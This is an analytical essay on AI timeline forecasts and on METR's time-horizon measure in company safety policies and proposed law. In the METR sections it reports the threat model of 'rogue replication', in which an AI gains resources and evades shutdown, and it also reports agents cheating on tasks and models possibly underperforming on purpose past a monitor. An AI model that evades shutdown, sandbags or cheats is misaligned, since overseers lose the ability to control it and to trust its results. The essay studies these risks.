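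Lifland had meanwhile revised the model, moving the median from 2027 to 2029 for the horizon-based method and from 2028 to 2030 for the other. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. That seems right for the superexponential curve, since a later median doesn't justify its shape. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a fair reason to guess, but readers can mistake the output of a simulation with many inputs for a measurement.

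### Models that depend less on the horizon

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old forecast on 31 December. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Horizons in this model grow with effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, so progress slows if companies stop adding chips or researchers. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old forecast did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

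The forecast still depended on a required horizon, the length of task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability. At his new doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

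Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the model was far too sensitive to horizons. It has 33 parameters, and the one that sets whether doublings get easier could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out his alternative, which has eight parameters and uses no time horizon:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

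f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The exponents α and ζ limit how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v is how quickly automation increases as AI improves, and σ is again the logistic S-curve.

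Kwa's model gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. It makes several cautious assumptions, including that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it and that time horizons don't grow superexponentially. He thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

Kwa's model needs no estimate of what horizon is enough, but it relies on a guess about how much AI must improve to automate more work. His inputs imply that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He calls his inputs educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the exercise. Still, surveys and experiments on how much AI helps researchers could narrow those guesses, whereas nobody knows how to measure the required horizon.

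The AI Futures Project came to share much of this view. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" of relying on horizons and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for the Automated Coder, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. For uplift minus one to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which from August 2026 gives May 2028.

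The threshold is much less of a problem here. The full model gives an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months. But current uplift is hard to measure. AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found as little as 1.04 and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. Those two starting points are 31 months apart at Kokotajlo's doubling time. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate their own gains.

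### How the 2025 predictions turned out

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to check its accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They revised this to about 75% in July as more data came in.

The average combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. The result also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66%, while a plain average over individual predictions gives 75%.

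METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group had originally published. That graph contained an error, which was part of what titotal had complained about. People who judged *AI 2027* by the graph would have concluded that horizons were growing about a third more slowly than predicted, when the pace was very close to the model's actual prediction.

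Kokotajlo also uses the grade to forecast. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

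Even at 65%, the scenario was unusual in overestimating the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored other forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

### The November 2026 update

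On 10 November, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company would rather have a SAR and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. Because a SAR must also be able to do the coding, the new forecast implies automated coding by 2027 too. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

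The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the company's progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the scenario, AI has that effect around April 2027, five months later. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

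The median date for a SAR depends on the method:

| Method | Median for the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
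| Extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

None of the four extrapolations uses a time horizon. The earliest date deserves the least trust, because it comes from the small share of runs that happened to match METR's estimate. If the model was wrong about why progress would speed up, those runs may also be wrong about later progress. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly and warned of possible errors.

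According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, they also acknowledge that a published curve supports the 1.9-fold figure, but that there is far less public evidence for the 80% share and the 1.7-fold figure that follows from it. METR itself called the 80% a guess. If the true share were 50%, AI would have raised the pace 1.45-fold. Under METR's alternative assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the total also ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

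Kwa's formula gives another reason for caution. With α at 0.2, which is within his range, AI would have to multiply research labour about 14-fold to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. In April, Anthropic's staff put their own coding uplift at about 4-fold. Either the uplift has risen a lot since then, or AI helps in ways the formula leaves out, such as by reducing the computing power wasted on bad experiments, or 1.7 is too high.

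Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but that is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli also argues that METR's report has no bearing on whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that outdoes experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

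### Whether any horizon would be enough

Anyone who still wants to forecast from METR's trend has to choose a required horizon. Making it ten times longer adds log2(10), or 3.3, doublings. That is 12 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 and 23 months at the original seven. The dates below start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out:

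| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 10 months | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 100 months | April 2029 | October 2031 |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add another 9 or 17 months, depending on the pace, if the ratio between the two horizons matches GPT-5's. At the faster pace, even a hundredfold disagreement about the required horizon changes the date by only two years. This is the best argument for attempting such a forecast without knowing the threshold.

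Sceptics reply that there may be no horizon length at which an AI could replace a company's engineers. If an engineer's job includes necessary work that an AI always fails, a longer horizon on other tasks won't let the company do without engineers. An AI could in principle complete year-long tasks that a program can score and still be unable to decide what to build. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in their August update that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

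*Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains why forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected later dates. Its examples of what is missing are choosing an approach, dividing the work among a team of agents and putting the results together, all of which someone has to do even on a well-defined project.

Lifland and Jurkovic had tried to allow for this in their other method. They add time after the point where RE-Bench saturates and horizons reach about a month, to cover further gaps such as handling large codebases, working without ready-made tests and managing several projects at once. The median estimates for all the gaps, including those in cost and speed, total about 25 months of progress at the 2024 rate for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. For working without ready-made tests alone, the estimates are 6, 3 and 18 months respectively.

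*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who argues that such lists of gaps have a bad record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real programming than today's are. That is true, but even the top models on the ECI fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI might not need to handle every long task at the outset, because if its horizon grows fast enough, it will always be able to do the next task by the time that task comes up. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland doesn't feel he fully understands this argument. The argument works only if the tasks that hold up research are long versions of tasks AI can already do. If they need judgement, and AI's judgement improves more slowly, its horizon on METR's tasks could keep doubling while people still limited the pace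 of research.

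## Time horizons in safety policies, risk reports and law

Anthropic wrote task length into its safety policy before METR had published any time horizons. In October 2024 it added a checkpoint to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. A model would reach the checkpoint once it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic intended the checkpoint as an early warning and aimed to have stronger security ready or nearly ready by the time a model reached it.

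The checkpoint didn't specify a success rate, so people can disagree about when models reached it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of just over two hours at a 50% success rate in September 2025, but at 80%, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was still little more than an hour in February 2026.

The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for the pace of research instead. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of that research rather than more computing power or other inputs. In the years between the two versions, METR relied on time horizons to judge whether new models were dangerous.

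### Why METR judged GPT-5 low-risk

METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025 and its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November. In the November report, METR considered two dangers. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is AI capable of "rogue replication", meaning it can acquire the resources it needs to run, keep them and evade shutdown. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely unless at least one of these comes first.

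GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that neither danger was likely even after further "incremental development", which it defined as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That gain had lengthened the horizon by 47% on the task suite METR used then, so another gain of that size would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. At a doubling time of four to seven months, models would reach that horizon in two to four months. METR later moved away from this definition because it was circular. It expressed the allowance for progress as an amount of progress, so the finding had no expiry date.

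In November, METR set the allowance at six months. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in use 60 days before release. It then resampled its data to get many plausible pairs of horizon and growth rate, and projected each pair forward to April 2026. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR took as the worst case. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, and considered a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

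On these figures, GPT-5 was 3.1 doublings short of 20 hours. Those doublings would take about 22 months at the original doubling time of seven months, or a little over a year at four months.

METR's case that 20 hours was too short rests mostly on the time needed to check AI's work and on how agents perform outside benchmarks, rather than on the success curve. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. If checking an AI's code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, even an AI that writes instantly can't speed up the work more than tenfold. METR thinks checking often takes longer than that. Agents also did worse outside benchmarks. Models that solved hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers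 took 19% longer with AI tools, although METR says they believed the tools had made them faster.

METR also tried scoring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more generously:

| Scoring | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven tasks that seemed faulty | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR called even the last figure far from concerning. But the top of that figure's confidence interval was 17.4 hours before any further progress. METR's projection had raised the top of the standard interval from 5 hours 50 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 2.3, and the same factor would raise 17.4 hours to 40 hours. This calculation combines several unfavourable assumptions, and METR had a good reason to reject one of them, since an agent that cheats hasn't done the work. Still, the 20-hour bound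 did depend on those judgements about cheating and faulty tasks.

METR's report also relied on OpenAI's word. In response to a checklist from METR, OpenAI said that it hadn't suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's results. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR did not verify these answers. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

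The suite could barely have measured a horizon of 20 hours. METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best result any real agent had achieved on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could therefore show that a model was well below the level it worried about, but it would have struggled to show that a model had reached that level. Two software projects that METR thought would take a person over 20 hours provided a more direct check. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each.

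Judging by METR's public measurements, the projection held for OpenAI but not for the industry. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from early 2026, had a horizon of under eight hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's change of task suite in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same increase would turn the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes into nearly 21 hours, so a limit in hours means little unless it specifies the task suite.

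METR used the time horizon only to rule out danger, and a test that overstates agents' abilities suits this purpose well. If agents do better on METR's tidy tasks than in real work, a short horizon on those tasks is good evidence that they can't do long projects elsewhere, while a long horizon is weak evidence that they can. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's own records is a serious problem for forecasts, but it makes METR's findings of low risk more reliable.

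By the autumn of 2026, the reported horizons of the best models were about a working week, twice METR's old bound of 20 hours. Once a model passes that bound, METR can no longer use its 2025 argument to show that the model is safe, though passing it doesn't make the model dangerous.

### What METR used instead

METR warned in August 2025 that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work. In June 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. It reports that it couldn't get one and would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on results that looked roughly on trend and a little supporting evidence from Anthropic.

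"On trend" was reassuring in 2025, when the trend was far below any level of concern, but it is much less so once the trend is about to reach that level. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a similar phrase. It calls the risk from automated research low because the model is well below the company's own researchers and speeds up their work "in line with current trends". Its summary gives no task length, so outsiders have no number to compare with the next model's.

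METR (2026) based its own assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR supplemented this information with its own tests over ten working days. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month focused on whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR states that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

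In its observations of 23 September, METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to automate AI research fully. The observations again relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This division of work is transparent, but the summary is very different from a published score on a fixed set of tasks.

Company staff can also say how much AI helps them, but METR has criticized this kind of evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the absence of any public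 report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field suggested that the model couldn't do it. It would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence.

METR has also proposed a measure in money, called the "expenditure horizon". People and agents can both improve a piece of software by spending more, but each gain costs more than the last. The expenditure horizon is the budget beyond which further gains cost less from people than from agents. METR (2026) tried this on a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, where a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The measure includes the cost of running the agent and its experiments, which an ordinary time horizon leaves out. It still requires a result that a program can measure, so it wouldn't help with research judgement.

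### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

METR's most thorough substitute for the time horizon is its November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

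The estimate that progress had sped up 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

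The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a factor of two, well inside that interval, so we can't tell from the data whether the company has exceeded it. The two rates also have slightly different baselines. METR compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AP (2026) used a third baseline when it summarised METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. It also left out that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

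Anthropic was already close to the early warning threshold in the summer. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

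At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without treating the threshold as triggered, and Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

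The last two positions may be compatible if the company's judgement on Mythos 5.2 concerned only what that model could be seen to do. Acting on expected progress is sensible in principle, because safeguards take time to build. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a company's forecast of its own research, and in this case METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative. A time horizon measured on a public task suite would have been easier to verify, though less relevant to whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

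### What governments and other companies use

Governments use METR's chart mainly as background. Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science of AI capabilities and risks. He says the 2026 edition found that capabilities were progressing faster than people's ability to track them. Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the chart more than the latest point, which is sensible given how wide the confidence intervals have become.

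Fox's own dates show how easily a forecast can be distorted before it reaches a policymaker. Starting from a 12-hour horizon in early 2026 and doubling every seven months, he expects AI to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. These dates match the trend if a week means 168 hours. But METR counts working time, so a week is about 40 hours and a month about 167. The same trend then reaches a week in early 2027, a month in spring 2028 and a year of 2,000 hours in mid-2030, each about a year or more earlier than Fox's date.

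Few formal rules seem to mention task length. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets its thresholds for AI self-improvement by how much a model helps or speeds up researchers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, takes a similar approach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has developers define their own measurable risk tiers and estimate when their models will reach the next one. A developer could use a time horizon for that but doesn't have to.

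Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would need an agreed measure of growth. The limit could be a minimum doubling time for the time horizon, but METR's January revision changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. The limit could instead use an index like the ECI, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration on such an index ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the method, so a company accused of breaking the limit could cite the lower figure.

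### A rule that starts in 18 months

Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. In that time the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(18/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. The factor is 6 if D is seven months and 32 if D is 3.6. A law passed when the best models have a 50% horizon of one working week would therefore take effect when they can do tasks of about six weeks, or of nearly eight months.

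Testing and publication add to this at both ends. Lawmakers work from published results, which describe models that developers and testers have known about for some time. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 came out 47 days after their date. If the first test under the new rule took as long to reach the public, the growth would be:

| Stage | Time | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
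|---|---|---|---|
| Observation to publication, before the law | 47 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Passing the law to its start | 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| Observation to publication, under the law | 47 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Total | 21 months | 8 times | 58 times |

A time horizon of one working week would have grown to two working months at the slower pace and to more than a working year at the faster one. The table also assumes that Congress passes the law as soon as it reads the evidence. For every six months of debate, the horizon grows by a further factor of 1.8 at the slower pace or 3.2 at the faster one.

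The same calculation shows when lawmakers would have to act. If, for illustration, they wanted a rule in force before models reached a one-month horizon (167 hours), they would have to pass it when the horizon was 28 hours, assuming a doubling time of seven months, or 5.2 hours, assuming 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and the horizon of a working week reported a year later exceeds 28 hours, so it is already too late to pass such a law in time under either assumption.

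Testing faster can recover only part of the delay, since removing both 47-day waits in the table would still leave the factors of 6 and 32. It also has drawbacks. OpenAI told METR on 12 November 2025 that a bug might have affected its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, although most of the results it finally published dated from after the warning.

A better remedy is for the law to create the power to act and let a regulator set the threshold that triggers it. No one would then have to choose a number until the 18 months had passed, and the regulator could change it when the trend or the test suite changed. Companies can also make their thresholds depend on expected progress, as Anthropic has done. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI shows how to do this with a time horizon, because it specifies how far ahead it extends, how long a model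 may have existed in secret, and how much bad luck it allows for.

### Whether a number should trigger safeguards

People can check later whether a numerical trigger was right. New measurements could contradict METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, but "well below the capability of our human researchers" is much harder to test. METR can also compare developers by running the same tasks on all their models, while each company has its own staff surveys and internal indices. Technical workers' reports of their own gains from AI are a weak basis for comparison. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts that the gain is that large.

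A time horizon can also give earlier warning than a measured speed-up in research, if there is a test that can measure it. A straight line between the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on a logarithmic scale passes 20 hours in about May 2026. METR reported that Anthropic's pace of research had doubled in November, six months later. But METR warned that May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its harder suite of tasks didn't appear until November. A trigger set at 20 hours would probably have gone off six months late because there was no suitable test.

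The problem gets worse as horizons lengthen. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thinks METR may be able to tell whether next year's AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether its horizon is over 200 hours. METR may also skip some releases, and a legal trigger can't work for a model whose horizon nobody has measured.

A company that faced burdensome duties above a certain horizon would also have reasons to report a low one, and could do so without falsifying anything. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at under an hour in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, though on a slightly different set of tasks. Choosing the Codex scaffold could have cut the reported figure by almost two thirds. A rule would have to specify the scaffold, the task suite, the budget and the treatment of cheating. For GPT-5.6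 Sol, the estimate was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheating was treated. A model might also underperform deliberately. METR found no sign of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the AI monitor it used had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test.

The most serious objection is that software tasks are the wrong tasks for assessing many dangers. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max excludes misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but considered the risk from automated research low. No limit on the software horizon would have detected the weapons risk. The 50% horizon also uses the wrong success rate for cases where one success in many attempts is enough to do harm.

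These objections count more against using a long horizon as proof of danger than against using a short one to decide which models can skip a fuller assessment of research automation. An eleven-week investigation of every model would be impossible, and METR has good reason to think that agents with horizons of a few minutes can't take over AI research. The cut-off has to be low enough to allow for progress. If a 20-hour horizon is still safe, allowing for six months of development plus 60 days of secret use puts the cut-off at about 9 hours if horizons double every seven months, and a little over 4 hours if they double every 3.6 months. Using the top of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate makes it harder for a model to qualify for skipping the fuller assessment.

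That range is close to the two to eight hours that Anthropic chose in 2024. The leading models have all passed it, so a regulator who used it as a cut-off would still have to investigate the companies that build them. The cut-off would only let the regulator skip investigating developers of weaker models.
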